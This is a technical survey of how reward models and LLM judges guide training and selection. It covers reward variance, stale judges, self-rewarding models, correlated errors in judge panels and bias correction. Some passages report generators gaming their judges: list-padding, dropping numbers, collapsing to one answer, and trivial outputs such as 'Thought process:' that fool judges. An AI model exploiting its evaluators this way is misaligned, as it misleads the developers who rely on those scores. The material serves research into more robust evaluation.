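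Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, ran an experiment that varies only the answers. They trained five reward models for one generator, a version of the small open model Pythia-2.8B. A share of the preference pairs came from the generator and the rest from UltraFeedback, a public collection of other models' answers. A separate reward model, ArmoRM, labelled every pair and served as the standard of quality, so none of the generator's verdicts entered the data. Accuracy here is the share of pairs that a reward model ranks as ArmoRM does, and guessing would give 50 per cent:

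| Pairs from the generator | Accuracy on the generator's answers | Accuracy on other models' answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| 25% | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| 50% | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 75% | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| 100% | 66.0% | 63.0% |

Drawing half the training data from the generator's outputs brought most of the improvement on the generator's answers and barely reduced performance on other answers. But all five reward models started from the generator's weights, so the experiment does not show how much a judge from another model family would gain.

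Outside labels may also add bias along with coverage. Malik and colleagues trained some of their reward models on a preference mixture that included answers from the Tulu generator, labelled by GPT-4o. These reward models ranked Tulu's answers higher than reward models trained on a different mixture did, whichever base model they started from. Perhaps GPT-4o's labels favoured Tulu's answers, or perhaps the reward models learned to give higher scores to the kind of answer they had seen most often. Either way, a bias that raises the scores of all Tulu's answers to a prompt equally is harmless when every candidate comes from Tulu, because it doesn't change their ranking.

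### What RewardBench 2 mismatched

The most direct evidence for keeping judge and generator close is the finding on RewardBench 2 that reward models with a different starting model often failed to improve the generator. The generator, Tulu 3 8B SFT, averaged 54.1 on a set of standard tests before reinforcement learning. Leaving out three deliberately weak reward models, the results were:

| Reward models | Number | RewardBench 2 score | Score from best-of-16 | Score after reinforcement learning |
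|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu start, matching prompts | 9 | 49.8–68.7 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
| Tulu start, other prompts | 2 | 65.6–66.7 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |
| Llama Instruct start, matching prompts | 3 | 69.4–72.9 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |

"Matching prompts" means that the reward model's training data included the prompts used in reinforcement learning. On average, a mismatch in prompts lowered performance by 2.3 points, and a mismatch in starting model lowered it by 4.5.

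The best-of-16 column casts doubt on the usual explanation, that the Llama-based judges failed because they were unfamiliar with the generator's writing. The Tulu generator wrote all 16 answers, and the Llama-based judges picked good ones better than any other judges, including those built on Tulu. Unfamiliarity therefore cannot explain their failure, at least not at the start of training.

The experiment also did not include an unrelated judge, since Llama 3.1 8B Instruct shares Tulu's base model. Malik and colleagues compared only reward models that share Tulu's tokenizer, the component that cuts text into tokens, because mixing tokenizers complicates reinforcement learning. This excluded judges built on Qwen or Gemma. The finding is based on three judges from the generator's own family. It suggests that belonging to the same family is not enough, but it does not show how a judge from another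 family would have done.

Among the matched judges, accuracy on the benchmark hardly affected the generator's results. One judge scored only 49.8 on the benchmark but still brought the generator to 60.2. The benchmark did not measure what made a judge good for training in this experiment.

### A useful reward spreads the answers apart

Razin and colleagues propose an explanation that does not depend on the judge being related to the generator. Reinforcement learning makes an answer more likely when its score is above the generator's average for that prompt and less likely when it is below. Suppose three answers score 7.1, 7.0 and 6.9, which differ from their average by +0.1, 0 and −0.1. If another judge gives the same answers 9, 7 and 5, the differences are twenty times as large, and so are the updates. Best-of-n would return the same answer with either judge, but the generator learns much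 faster from the one that separates the answers more.

The relevant quantity is the reward variance:

V = average over the generator's answers of (score − average score)²

It depends on the generator as well as the judge, since a judge may separate one model's typical answers widely and give another's nearly equal scores. The prompt offset drops out of it. Razin and colleagues prove that the time training needs to raise average quality by a fixed amount is at least

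constant × V^(−1/3)

where V is the reward variance at the start of training, averaged over prompts. An eightfold drop in variance doubles this minimum time. The proof starts from an earlier result that a small variance makes the gradient small. (The gradient is the direction and size of the next change to the model's weights.) It then shows that the gradient also cannot grow quickly during training, so the slow start lasts. The result holds even if the judge ranks every pair of answers correctly.

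This could explain the odd pattern in RewardBench 2. Malik and colleagues used a β of 0.05. At that value, the earlier formula for the optimal generator implies that a score difference of 0.2 multiplies the odds between two answers by about 55, while a difference of 0.05 multiplies them by only 2.7. A judge that ranks answers correctly but scores them close together would do very well at best-of-n and barely change the generator. This is still a conjecture, because Malik and colleagues do not report the reward variance of their judges. They repeated the failed runs with β at 0.0325, and the gap remained. But lowering β by that much has the same effect on the optimal generator as multiplying all the scores by about 1.5, which would not be enough if the scores were much too close together.

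In the Pythia experiment, reward variance rose from 0.31 for the reward model trained on none of the generator's answers to 0.63 for the one trained only on them. Training on the generator's outputs therefore increased variance as well as accuracy. Reward variance had a correlation of 0.83 with the gain in true quality after one pass through the prompts, across these five reward models and a sixth that ranked answers perfectly but gave them similar scores. The correlation was −0.28 for accuracy on the generator's answers and 0.94 for a combination of variance and accuracy. The exact correlations mean little because there were only six reward models, and the sixth was built to separate accuracy from variance. More strikingly, some imperfect reward models improved the generator faster at first than the true reward did.

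The advantage did not last. With longer training on an imperfect reward model, true quality levelled off sooner and could fall. Spread determines how fast training changes the generator, but whether those changes improve its outputs depends on the reward model's accuracy.

A judge can give a generator's outputs widely varying scores without coming from the same model family. Razin and colleagues also tested four public reward models on generators from the Pythia and Llama families. RM-Gemma-2B, which comes from neither family, had the highest reward variance for every generator. Training with it raised its own score the most, but it was too inaccurate for output quality to rise as well. The reward model that worked best differed from one generator to another.

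### Errors that speed up learning

Some judging errors can even help training. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, analyse a simplified generator that chooses among a fixed set of answers. A number called a logit sets each answer's probability, and when the answers have nothing in common, training changes it at the rate

probability of the answer × (its reward − the average reward)

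A common mediocre answer can be reinforced faster than a rare excellent one, because each answer's logit grows at a rate equal to its probability times the difference between its reward and the average reward. Suppose the excellent answer has a reward of 1 and a probability of 1 per cent, a mediocre one has a reward of 0.8 and a probability of 30 per cent, and all the others have a reward of −1. The average reward is −0.44, so the excellent answer's logit grows at 0.01 × 1.44, or 0.014, and the mediocre one's at 0.30 × 1.24, or 0.37. The generator quickly shifts towards the mediocre answer and can stay there for a very long time, because once it gives that answer almost every time, its rewards vary too little for it to learn much from them.

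Now suppose the judge wrongly gives the mediocre answer −1 as well. That answer's logit falls slightly and the excellent answer's grows at 0.020, so the generator moves directly toward the excellent answer. Shang and colleagues prove that the time saved can be arbitrarily large if the excellent answer is rare enough at the start.

They found a related effect when training Qwen3-1.7B to obey two constraints at once. When one constraint was much easier than the other, giving half a point for each could lead the model to learn only the easy one, while rewarding it only when it obeyed both taught it both. The opposite happened with some pairs of constraints, so there is no general rule against partial credit.

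By the same analysis, a judge's errors on answers that the generator almost never gives have little effect on training, because each answer's influence is weighted by its probability. But the guarantee that this effect is small weakens exponentially as training goes on. A judge can therefore misjudge an unusual kind of answer without doing harm until training makes that kind common.

None of this yet gives developers a reliable way to pick a judge. Shang and colleagues adjusted the usual accuracy measure to ignore errors unlikely to do harm, then tested it with 13 reward models and four generators. The adjusted measure usually predicted the results of training better than plain accuracy did, but its correlation with those results stayed below 0.4 and was negative in some settings. Developers still have to train a generator with a judge and measure the result to find out whether the judge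 suits it.

### How a fixed judge ages

Even a judge that suits today's generator may not suit the next one. Singh, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested this on competition mathematics in *On the Shelf Life of Finetuned LLM-Judges*. They sorted generators into a weaker, older group, which solved about 25 per cent of the problems, and a stronger, newer group, which solved about 45 per cent. Each test pair contained a right and a wrong answer from the same generator, labelled using known solutions. The researchers trained three models as judges, using three methods for each, and never trained a judge on answers from its own base model. A judge got credit only if it picked the right answer with the pair shown in both orders, so random guessing would score 25 per cent.

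All nine judges trained on the weaker group's answers did worse on the stronger group's, by 3.6 points on average. Most of this drop may be because a strong generator's mistakes are harder to spot, rather than because the judges aged. In the paper's full table of scores, the same three models also did worse on the stronger group's answers before any training as judges, by 3.5 points on average.

Retraining is a cleaner test because it compares two judges on the same answers. When judging the stronger group, judges trained on that group's answers beat those trained on the weaker group's by an average of 4.1 points (range 0.3 to 7.6). When judging the weaker group, they did about 1 point worse on average. Training on fresh answers therefore helped, and made judges only slightly worse at judging old ones.

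Training an old judge further on new answers worked less well than training one from scratch on them. In Singh and colleagues' table, further training raised accuracy on the stronger group from 33.9 to 37.2 per cent for the Llama judge, by only 0.7 points for the larger Mistral judge, and not at all for the smaller one, though they describe this approach as a balanced compromise. Judges trained from scratch were about 4 points more accurate than the updated ones, but they also had three passes through the new data, while the updated judges had one.

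Having seen the questions in training helped the judge at least as much as having seen the generator. The best judge scored 81 per cent on new answers to questions from its training data and 71 per cent on new questions. This fits the RewardBench 2 finding that mismatched prompts hurt performance. In reinforcement learning, the developer knows the training prompts in advance and can train the judge on them, but in best-of-n the prompts come from users and the developer can't know them all beforehand.

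The most recent evidence on ageing comes from programming agents. Li kept the judges fixed and compared 35 public agents on 250 real software issues. All the agents used the same basic software and differed mainly in their language model. The judges were current general-purpose models, and a patch counted as correct if it passed the project's tests. GPT-6 Sol accepted between 2 and 69 per cent of an agent's failed patches, depending on the agent. When Li compared agents on the same issues, false acceptance rose with the agent's ability, with an average correlation of 0.82 across three judges. False acceptance rates were 21 to 26 percentage points higher for the more able half of the agents than for the less able half.

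Li's results do not show why. Strong agents' failures may look more convincing, or the tests may reject some good patches. Human reviewers have not yet checked the patches independently.

Developers often try to correct for judge error by measuring it once and adjusting later results. Li shows why this can backfire. Say a judge accepts 90 per cent of right patches from both versions of an agent, but 40 per cent of wrong ones from the old version and 60 per cent from the new. If the old version is right 55 per cent of the time and the new one 60, the judge accepts 67.5 and 78 per cent of their patches. The true improvement is 5 points, and the judge shows 10.5. Correcting the new figure with the old error rates gives

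(78 − 40) / (0.90 − 0.40) = 76 per cent

so the improvement now appears to be 21 points. The division undoes the usual tendency of an imperfect judge to shrink differences, but it also magnifies any change in the judge's error rates.

To detect the problem, the developer needs labels for the new version's answers. Rescoring a fixed set of labelled answers would not reveal it, because that check detects changes in the judge, and the judge has not changed. In Li's comparisons on the software issues, once 80 tasks had such labels, adding the judge's verdicts narrowed the margin of error by only 5 per cent, so the judge could replace few of the labels needed to check it.

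### Retraining in rounds

The obvious remedy for a stale judge is to retrain it on the generator's latest answers. Wolf and colleagues did this for four rounds. In each round, the current generator wrote two answers to each of 1,000 prompts, and a gold reward model with 7 billion parameters labelled the better one. They then trained a new reward model on these labels, always from the same starting model, and trained the generator against it for 6,000 steps.

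Training the reward model on all the pairs collected so far worked far better than using only the newest pairs or an equal sample from every round. Pooling probably helped partly because it provided more data. By the fourth round, the pooled dataset was four times as large as either alternative. Old pairs may also preserve a reward model's ability to detect faults that the generator has stopped producing for now. With pooling, each round of reward-model training takes more compute than the last.

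The generator's starting point mattered too. Restarting it from the original model in every round was most reliable, although this discards the previous round's training. Generators that continued from the previous round often failed to recover if they had exploited the judge early. Training with a better judge does not automatically undo what the generator learned from a worse one, and a generator that has settled on one kind of answer produces few alternatives for the new judge to reward.

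Gains faded after the third round even though the gold model supplied every label. Developers whose labels came from the judge itself would face worse conditions.

### When the judge and the generator are the same model

In 2024, Weizhe Yuan and colleagues at Meta trained self-rewarding language models, in which the same model is both generator and judge. They first trained Llama 2 70B on a small set of human-written answers and human rankings. The model then wrote several answers to each new prompt, scored each out of five, and learned to prefer its highest-scoring answer to its lowest. The improved model repeated the process. In comparisons that GPT-4 judged, its win rate against a stronger model rose from roughly 10 to 20 per cent over three versions. Its agreement with human rankings also rose slightly. But its answers more than doubled in length, and GPT-4 was known to favour long answers,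 so quality may have improved less than the win rate suggests.

This judge was first trained on human rankings, then on labels it produced itself. Some later methods keep an outside source of truth throughout training. In RL Tango, which Kaiwen Zha and colleagues introduced in 2025, a generator and a verifier take turns training on mathematics problems. The verifier comments on each step of a solution, then judges whether the whole solution is correct. It earns a reward when that judgment matches a check against the known answer. The verifier therefore trains on the generator's latest mistakes without using the generator's own assessments as labels. However, nothing checks its comments on individual steps, and a solution with a wrong step can still reach the right answer.

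In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025), Sheikh Shafayat and colleagues trained a model on mathematics problems without using known answers. The model answered each problem many times and was rewarded for every answer that agreed with the majority. At first it improved almost as much as it would have with the real solutions. With prolonged training, its performance collapsed because it had learned to give the same final answer to every problem, which guarantees a majority.

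The early success makes sense if the model already gets most questions right. Training a model on its own majority answers makes it more consistent, which helps only where its most common answer is correct. If 60 per cent of its answers to a question are correct, the majority answer is usually correct, and training makes that answer more common. But if the model is asked for the capital of Australia and 80 per cent of its answers are "Sydney", the same procedure removes the correct answer, "Canberra".

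Separate models can make the same errors if each learns from the other. Suppose a generator names Sydney as Australia's capital 80 per cent of the time and Canberra 20 per cent, and the judge accepts only "Sydney". If the generator trains on what the judge accepts, it soon answers "Sydney" every time, and a new judge trained on its answers gets no examples of "Canberra". Agreement between the two has risen to 100 per cent, while the share of correct answers has fallen to zero. In 2026, Dietz raised this concern about systems and judges drifting together. A developer who tracks only the judge's approval rate would see steady progress, and would need labels from outside the pair, on the generator's current answers, to detect the decline. Training a critic to find the generator's mistakes does not remove that need, because something still has to establish which of the critic's objections are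 correct.

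## Panels of judges with different origins

A developer who cannot find a judge free of the generator's errors can combine several judges and hope that their mistakes cancel out. Judges from different companies or base models seem like the best candidates, because averaging reduces the effect of a mistake that only one judge makes. The panel helps less when its members often make the same mistake.

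### What averaging removes

Suppose J judges score the same answer, each judge's response error has variance σ², and the errors of any two judges have correlation r. The average error is the sum of the J errors divided by J, so its variance is 1/J² times a sum of J variances, each equal to σ², and J(J − 1) covariances, each equal to rσ²:

variance of the average error = σ² × (1 + (J − 1)r) / J

If r is zero, this is σ²/J. For any other r, the panel reduces the variance as much as a smaller number of independent judges would:

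effective number = J / (1 + (J − 1)r)

With four judges and a correlation r of 0.65, the effective number of independent judges is 4/2.95, or 1.36. Adding more judges with the same correlation cannot raise it above 1/r, which here is 1.54, because averaging does not remove the error they share.

Suppose a panel uses best-of-n to choose among 16 candidates. The candidates' quality follows a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1, and each judge's errors also have variance 1. The expected quality of the chosen answer is then 1.77/√(1 + v), where v is the variance of the panel's average error and 1.77 is the average maximum of 16 draws from a standard bell curve.

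| Panel | v | Effective number | Expected quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| One judge | 1.00 | 1 | 1.25 |
| Four judges, r = 0.65 | 0.74 | 1.36 | 1.34 |
| Unlimited judges, r = 0.65 | 0.65 | 1.54 | 1.37 |
| Four independent judges | 0.25 | 4 | 1.58 |
| A perfect judge | 0 | – | 1.77 |

The four correlated judges give only about a quarter of the improvement that four independent judges would. A single judge could match them by choosing among about 21 candidates instead of 16. A single judge with half the error variance would reach 1.44, which is higher than any number of judges with this correlation could reach.

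### Programs written separately

Software engineers tried the same idea decades ago. In N-version programming, several teams write a program from one specification, all the versions run together, and the majority output wins. The method relies on independently developed programs failing independently. Knight and Leveson (1986) tested this in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* by running 27 versions, written by programmers at two universities, on a million inputs each. Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) report in *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment* that the versions were individually very reliable, but that two or more of them failed on the same input far more often than independence would predict.

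Eckhardt and Lee had published an explanation in 1985, which is that some inputs are hard for everyone. Let θ be the chance that a randomly chosen programmer's version fails on a given input. Two versions written without any contact both fail on that input with probability θ², and averaging over all inputs gives

chance that both fail = (average θ)² + variance of θ

The variance is zero only if every input is equally hard. Suppose a tenth of inputs are hard, half of all versions fail on any given hard input, and no version fails on the rest. Each version then fails on 5 per cent of inputs on average. If their failures were independent, two versions would fail together on 0.25 per cent of inputs, but they fail together on 2.5 per cent, even though neither was copied from the other.

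Butler and Finelli argued in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that failures in safety-critical software are too rare for experiments to establish whether programs fail independently. But judges make mistakes often enough for researchers to measure how their errors overlap.

### How many votes nine judges are worth

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, calculated the effective number for nine language models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. In the main test, the models read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had labelled each pair, and the most common label counted as correct. The judges' errors had an average pairwise correlation of 0.39, which gave the nine judges an effective number of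 2.18. Five judges reached 1.96, and adding more similar judges could not raise the effective number above about 2.6.

Kohli also simulated how accurate the majority vote would be if the same judges erred independently, and repeated the comparison on three other datasets:

| Task | Majority of nine | Best single judge | Nine independent judges (simulated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence pairs (MNLI) | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
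| Sentence pairs (SNLI) | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| Choosing an explanation (AlphaNLI) | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| Choosing the better answer (RewardBench) | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

The best single judge matched or beat the panel every time. But a developer needs labelled examples to know which judge is best, so a panel may still be safer when there are none.

Eckhardt and Lee's explanation probably accounts for more of this than the study suggests. The simulation allowed for difficulty by grouping items by how much the human annotators disagreed, and difficulty measured this way explained only 7 per cent of the shortfall on the main test. But a sentence pair that people find easy may still be hard for every language model. The labels may also contribute, because where annotators split, several judges may share a defensible minority reading and all be marked wrong. The effective number was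 still only 2.67 on the pairs where at least 80 per cent of annotators agreed, so the labels cannot explain the whole shortfall.

Choosing judges from different families hardly helped. Errors correlated at 0.44 within a family and 0.39 between families, and the three most correlated pairs were all from different families, with Claude and Gemini highest at 0.60. A panel of the most accurate judge from each of the seven families had an effective number of 1.93. Seven judges with the average correlation would have had 2.09, so picking the best from each family made the panel slightly less diverse. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised the average correlation to 0.46.

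### Checking by self, by relative and by stranger

Kohli's judges labelled fixed items, but a judge used for selection checks what a generator wrote. Lu and colleagues tested this kind of checking across nine tasks. Verifier gain, the improvement from keeping only accepted answers, was smallest when models checked their own answers, somewhat larger when they checked answers from models in the same family, and largest when they checked answers from other families. Qwen3 and DeepSeek models gained almost nothing from checking themselves, perhaps partly because they already check their work while solving a problem. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96 per cent of Qwen3's answers and 73 per cent of DeepSeek's, but in only 1 to 2 per cent of those from the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models. Even when the judge and generator came from different families, the judge accepted more wrong answers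 when its own solutions resembled the generator's.

The averages for the three arrangements are not directly comparable, because they involve different generators. A strong model checking its own answers has few mistakes to remove, but when it checks other families, some of the generators are weaker and make many more. If a judge accepts 90 per cent of right answers and 30 per cent of wrong ones, whoever wrote them, keeping only the accepted answers raises accuracy by 6 points for a generator that is right 90 per cent of the time and by 25 points for one that is right half the time. The families also overlap, because the DeepSeek models of this size are Qwen and Llama models trained on text from DeepSeek-R1.

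*LLMs as a Jury* (Liu, 2026) avoids the first problem by giving every method the same 12 candidates from one generator, Qwen3-235B. In one method, Qwen3 scored its own candidates. Another method chose the most common final answer among the 12. In the third, Qwen3 and three models from other companies (DeepSeek-V3.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Kimi-K2.5) each solved the problem once without seeing the candidates, and their most common answer decided which candidate to keep.

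| Test | Own scores | Own majority | Four-model panel | Perfect selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (30 competition problems) | 30.0% | 36.7% | 56.7% | 56.7% |
| OlympiadBench (674 olympiad problems) | 62.2% | 65.4% | 72.6% | 79.1% |
| MATH-500 (500 mathematics problems) | 93.2% | 95.2% | 96.6% | 98.6% |
| GPQA (198 graduate science questions) | 26.3% | 33.3% | 35.9% | 53.0% |

The panel also did at least as well as four purpose-trained judges on the same candidates. On MATH-500, it scored 96.6 per cent against 95.6 for the strongest of them, a difference within the margin of error.

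Some of the panel's advantage must come from the ability of its extra members rather than their independence. On AIME 2024, the four models' majority answer was right 70 per cent of the time, nearly twice as often as the generator's own. Liu therefore compared panels of different models with repeated samples from one model of equal accuracy. The mixed panels still scored 12.5 to 16.7 points higher, though on only 30 problems. Chen found a smaller benefit in a similar comparison. Three different models beat three samples from the best model by 2.7 points on average, and by a statistically insignificant 2.0 points on MATH-500.

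When judges differ in accuracy, a panel's majority vote is often less accurate than its best member. Chen tried all 455 possible panels of three from a pool of 15 models, and on the harder test the majority was on average 10 points less accurate than the panel's best member. Two mediocre models can outvote a good one even when their errors are fairly independent of the good model's.

Liu's correlations suggest that most of the benefit of a mixed panel comes from using different models at all, and relatively little from going outside the family. Errors correlated at 0.68 between samples from one model, 0.52 between Qwen models of different sizes and 0.47 between models from different families. At these correlations, a panel of four is equivalent to 1.32, 1.56 and 1.66 independent judges, respectively.

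### When every model is wrong

If every model on a panel gives a wrong answer, no method of voting or choosing among their answers can produce the right one. Chen had 67 models attempt 330 problems from MATH-500, and every model failed on the same 17 (5.2 per cent). Choosing among their answers could therefore have solved at most 94.8 per cent of the problems, compared with 83.6 per cent for the best single model.

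Pairwise correlations predict this ceiling poorly. Chen fitted a statistical model to them, and it predicted that all 67 models would fail together on only 2.1 per cent of problems. The prediction was accurate for two models but underestimated joint failures by a steadily larger margin as the pool grew. The size of the gap is uncertain because it is based on 17 problems, and a few faulty answer keys would look exactly like problems that no model can solve.

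These models were solving problems, but the same limit applies to judges. If every judge on a panel accepts the same wrong answer, the panel will accept it too, however the votes are weighted.

### Disagreement as an alarm

Developers might hope to spot trouble by looking for answers that divide the panel. Suppose the judges share the same prompt offset, and measure disagreement as the average squared distance between each judge's score and the panel's mean. Its expected value, which Afrin and Shihab derive, is

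expected disagreement = σ² × (1 − r) × (J − 1) / J

Each judge's error variance, σ², is the sum of the disagreement within the panel and the variance of the panel's average error. As the judges' errors become more correlated, the judges disagree less and averaging removes less of the error. For four judges with σ² = 1, independent errors give a disagreement of 0.75 and leave a variance of 0.25 in the panel's score. At a correlation of 0.65 the figures are 0.26 and 0.74, and at 0.95 they are 0.04 and 0.96.

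Disagreement among the judges can also be a false alarm. If one judge scores every answer to a prompt two points lower than the others do, disagreement rises but the ranking of the answers stays the same.

Panels are more often right when their judges agree. Kohli's nine judges were unanimous on 319 of the 1,000 sentence pairs in the main test and were right on 90.9 per cent of them, compared with 63.1 per cent of the rest. But independent judges would have been wrong on only about 0.02 per cent of the unanimous pairs, instead of 9.1 per cent. When Liu's panel was unanimous, it was right 99.5 per cent of the time on MATH-500 but only 76.9 per cent on GPQA. Some of its unanimous mistakes in science happened because every model followed the same convention, such as giving a quantity in the textbook's usual unit when the question required another.

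These results fit the formula if some questions are harder than others. Hard questions divide the judges and cause more mistakes, so a split vote suggests a hard question. Best-of-n compares answers to a single question, so this clue is largely absent. Disagreement is therefore probably more useful for deciding which questions to send to a person than which answer to keep.

Liu also applied the idea to code, counting two programs as agreeing if they gave the same outputs on a set of inputs. When all the models' programs agreed, they passed held-out tests 95.2 per cent of the time, against 52.9 per cent when they disagreed. This is close to N-version programming, which was once too expensive for most uses. Language models have made extra versions cheap, and Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports that people are experimenting with the method again.

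### Weighting the judges

A panel can give more weight to its better or more independent judges instead of taking a plain average. Kohli tried established methods for doing this, some with access to the correct labels, and the stable ones closed at most 11 per cent of the gap between the panel and independent judges.

Zhao, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, attack the shared errors directly. Their method treats each score as a mixture of hidden factors, of which one is quality and others might be length or a formal style. It takes the inverse of the covariance matrix of the judges' scores and splits it in two:

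inverse covariance = sparse part − low-rank part

The sparse part captures links between particular pairs of judges, and the low-rank part captures factors that affect many judges at once. The method then picks out the factor that represents quality and weights the judges by how closely they follow it.

With panels of 11 to 20 small models, CARE predicted human ratings better than a plain average on all six scoring datasets, reducing the error by 5 to 33 per cent. A variant for categories and preferences beat the average on all six datasets of that kind, by 1 to 13 percentage points. CARE also helped against some crude tricks that fool many judges at once. When an "answer" consisted only of the words "Thought process:", a majority of judges marked it correct 67 per cent of the time, even though they were given the true answer. CARE reduced this rate to zero, but when the answer was just the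 word "Solution", it reduced the rate only from 56 to 37 per cent.

By default, CARE assumes that the strongest factor in the judges' scores is quality. If the scores depend more on length than on quality, CARE will treat length as quality. The scores alone cannot reveal this error, for the reason given earlier, so Zhao and colleagues suggest using a small set of human ratings when the assumption is doubtful. It seems most doubtful in best-of-n, where the candidates come from one generator and may differ more in length or style than in quality.

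Afrin and Shihab tested CARE and five other ways of combining judges in that setting. A very small generator wrote 32 answers to each of 120 school mathematics problems, and five reward models scored them. A plain average picked a correct answer on 10.0 per cent of the problems, CARE on 9.2 per cent, the best single judge on 7.5 per cent, and the three remaining methods on 10.8 per cent each. None of these differed significantly from the plain average. CARE may need more than five judges to work well, and the test was hard for every method because only 37 per cent of the problems had a correct answer among the 32.

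In this test, the panel of five picked a correct answer 2.8 percentage points more often than a single judge did on average. The clearer benefit was that the panel overstated the winner's quality less. The earlier formulas show why a panel can reduce this overstatement even when its choices are hardly better. With 16 candidates and a correlation of 0.65, going from one judge to four raises expected quality by only 0.09, but lowers the winner's expected overstatement from 1.25 to 0.99. About 88 per cent of the remaining overstatement comes from error that all four judges share.

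In a separate audit by Afrin and Shihab, four real reward models had an effective number of about 1.5. The true figure could be somewhat higher because the audit used another reward model as its anchor, and that model's noise counts as shared error.

### What happens when a generator trains against a panel

In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) tested how much a judge's origin matters. They pretrained T5, a small language model, five times at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed, which set the starting weights and the sample of text. They then fine-tuned each copy five times on the same preference data, again with different seeds. The resulting 25 reward models of each size were almost equally accurate on held-out data, but two from different pretraining runs usually picked different winners from 16 new candidate answers.

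Each reward model's scores have an arbitrary zero point. This is harmless when a panel averages the scores, but it makes their median or minimum meaningless. Eisenstein and colleagues therefore added a term to the training loss that pushed the sum of the two scores in each preference pair towards zero.

One study compared panels of five reward models from different pretraining runs with panels whose members differed only in fine-tuning. On a summarisation task, each judge picked the best of n answers from the generator. Answers picked by a single reward model beat the generator's ordinary answers 85.3 per cent of the time on average, compared with 87.3 per cent for panels that differed only in fine-tuning and 90 per cent for panels that differed in pretraining. A larger reward model trained on the same preference data judged these comparisons, so it may have shared some of the panels' errors.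 PaLM 2, a separate language model, also rated the panels' choices above those of single reward models. In its ratings, separate pretraining gave panels an advantage on summaries but not on a dialogue task.

Subtracting a penalty for disagreement from the panel's score made little difference, and the plain average usually did about as well as any other rule. Similarly, Adam Gleave and Geoffrey Irving had found in 2022 that using disagreement between reward models to choose which answers people should label was no better than choosing at random. They suspected that their reward models were too alike because they all came from one pretrained model.

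Generators still exploited the panel during reinforcement learning, even though its members had been pretrained separately. On the dialogue task, about 8 per cent of both the preferred and the rejected answers in the preference data were lists. After training against the panel, about half of the generator's answers were lists. Summaries doubled in length when the reward was human preference. When the reward was factual consistency, they became shorter and dropped numbers, which leaves fewer claims to get wrong. Training against each member individually produced similar changes, so no member of the panel counteracted them.

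Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that the reward models disagree usefully about answers close to their training data, but that reinforcement learning moves the generator towards answers far from that data, where all the reward models extrapolate wrongly in the same direction. The panel's members shared an architecture, a text corpus and a set of preference labels, so the experiment does not show whether judges trained on different data would have caught these faults.

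## Training methods that reduce shared bias

Averaging a panel's judgments cannot remove an error that every judge makes, so developers have also tried to train the error out of the judge. Some methods subtract a bias, which developers must first identify. Others train the judge on contrasting pairs, which requires knowing what makes one answer better than another. Methods that search for unknown faults require neither kind of knowledge, but something outside the judge and the generator has to confirm that a suspected fault is real.

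### Subtracting a known bias

In 2024, Lichang Chen and colleagues introduced ODIN, a reward model designed to ignore length. It has two final layers, or heads, which read the same internal state and each give a score. Training fits the sum of the two scores to the labels on the preference pairs. Extra terms in the loss push one head's scores to rise with the answer's length and the other's to be unrelated to it. After training, the developer discards the length head and uses the other head's score. This nearly eliminated the correlation between reward and length, but the developer has to choose which bias to remove before training the judge.

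Fein and colleagues instead correct a finished reward model. To find the direction in its activations that corresponds to length, they take concise and padded correct answers like those in their length experiment, and record the model's last hidden layer at the end of each answer. They then calculate

p = average activation for padded answers − average activation for concise answers, scaled to length 1

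new activation = activation − α × (p · activation) × p

The dot product measures how far an activation extends along p, and α sets how much of that component to remove. The final layer then computes the score from the new activation. Suppose that layer adds half a point for each unit along p. A padded answer at 3 units gets 1.5 points from this component, and a concise one at 1 unit gets 0.5. Setting α = 1 removes both contributions, and with them the padded answer's one-point advantage.

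The table gives the share of comparisons in which each reward model preferred a correct answer to an incorrect one, before and after the correction:

| Reward model | Concise correct answer | Padded correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% → 45.8% | 83.7% → 46.6% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% → 78.9% | 67.5% → 75.9% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% → 84.5% | 71.0% → 81.4% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% → 81.9% | 56.2% → 75.5% |
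| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% → 75.3% | 67.7% → 69.8% |

The correction removes the old DeBERTa model's bias toward longer answers and reduces the newer models' bias against them. But it does not make the models better at judging, and DeBERTa's accuracy after correction is no better than chance.

The same correction also reduces bias against hedged answers. When Fein and colleagues put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" before the correct answer, the reward models' accuracy fell by an average of 22.6 points. After the correction, the change ranged from a loss of 1.8 points to a gain of 3.6. The corrected models also came closer to rewarding hedging that reflects real uncertainty. On a general knowledge test, Skywork-Llama-8B had almost always preferred the direct version of a correct answer to the hedged one. After the correction, it preferred the direct version on 65 per cent of the questions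 it could answer and 34 per cent of those it got wrong.

Removing too much can destroy useful information. In another test, the researchers added "low", "medium" or "high" confidence to answers and measured the correlation between the level a reward model preferred and the model's own accuracy. For Skywork-Qwen-8B, the correlation rose from 0.18 to 0.39 with α = 1 but fell to 0.01 with α = 1.5. For Skywork-Llama-8B, it fell from 0.35 to 0.13 with α = 1. The developer therefore needs labelled examples to set α, as well as the contrasting pairs to find p.

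In best-of-64 selection on school mathematics, the length correction raised average accuracy only from 62.1 to 62.8 per cent, perhaps because length decided few of the choices between right and wrong answers.

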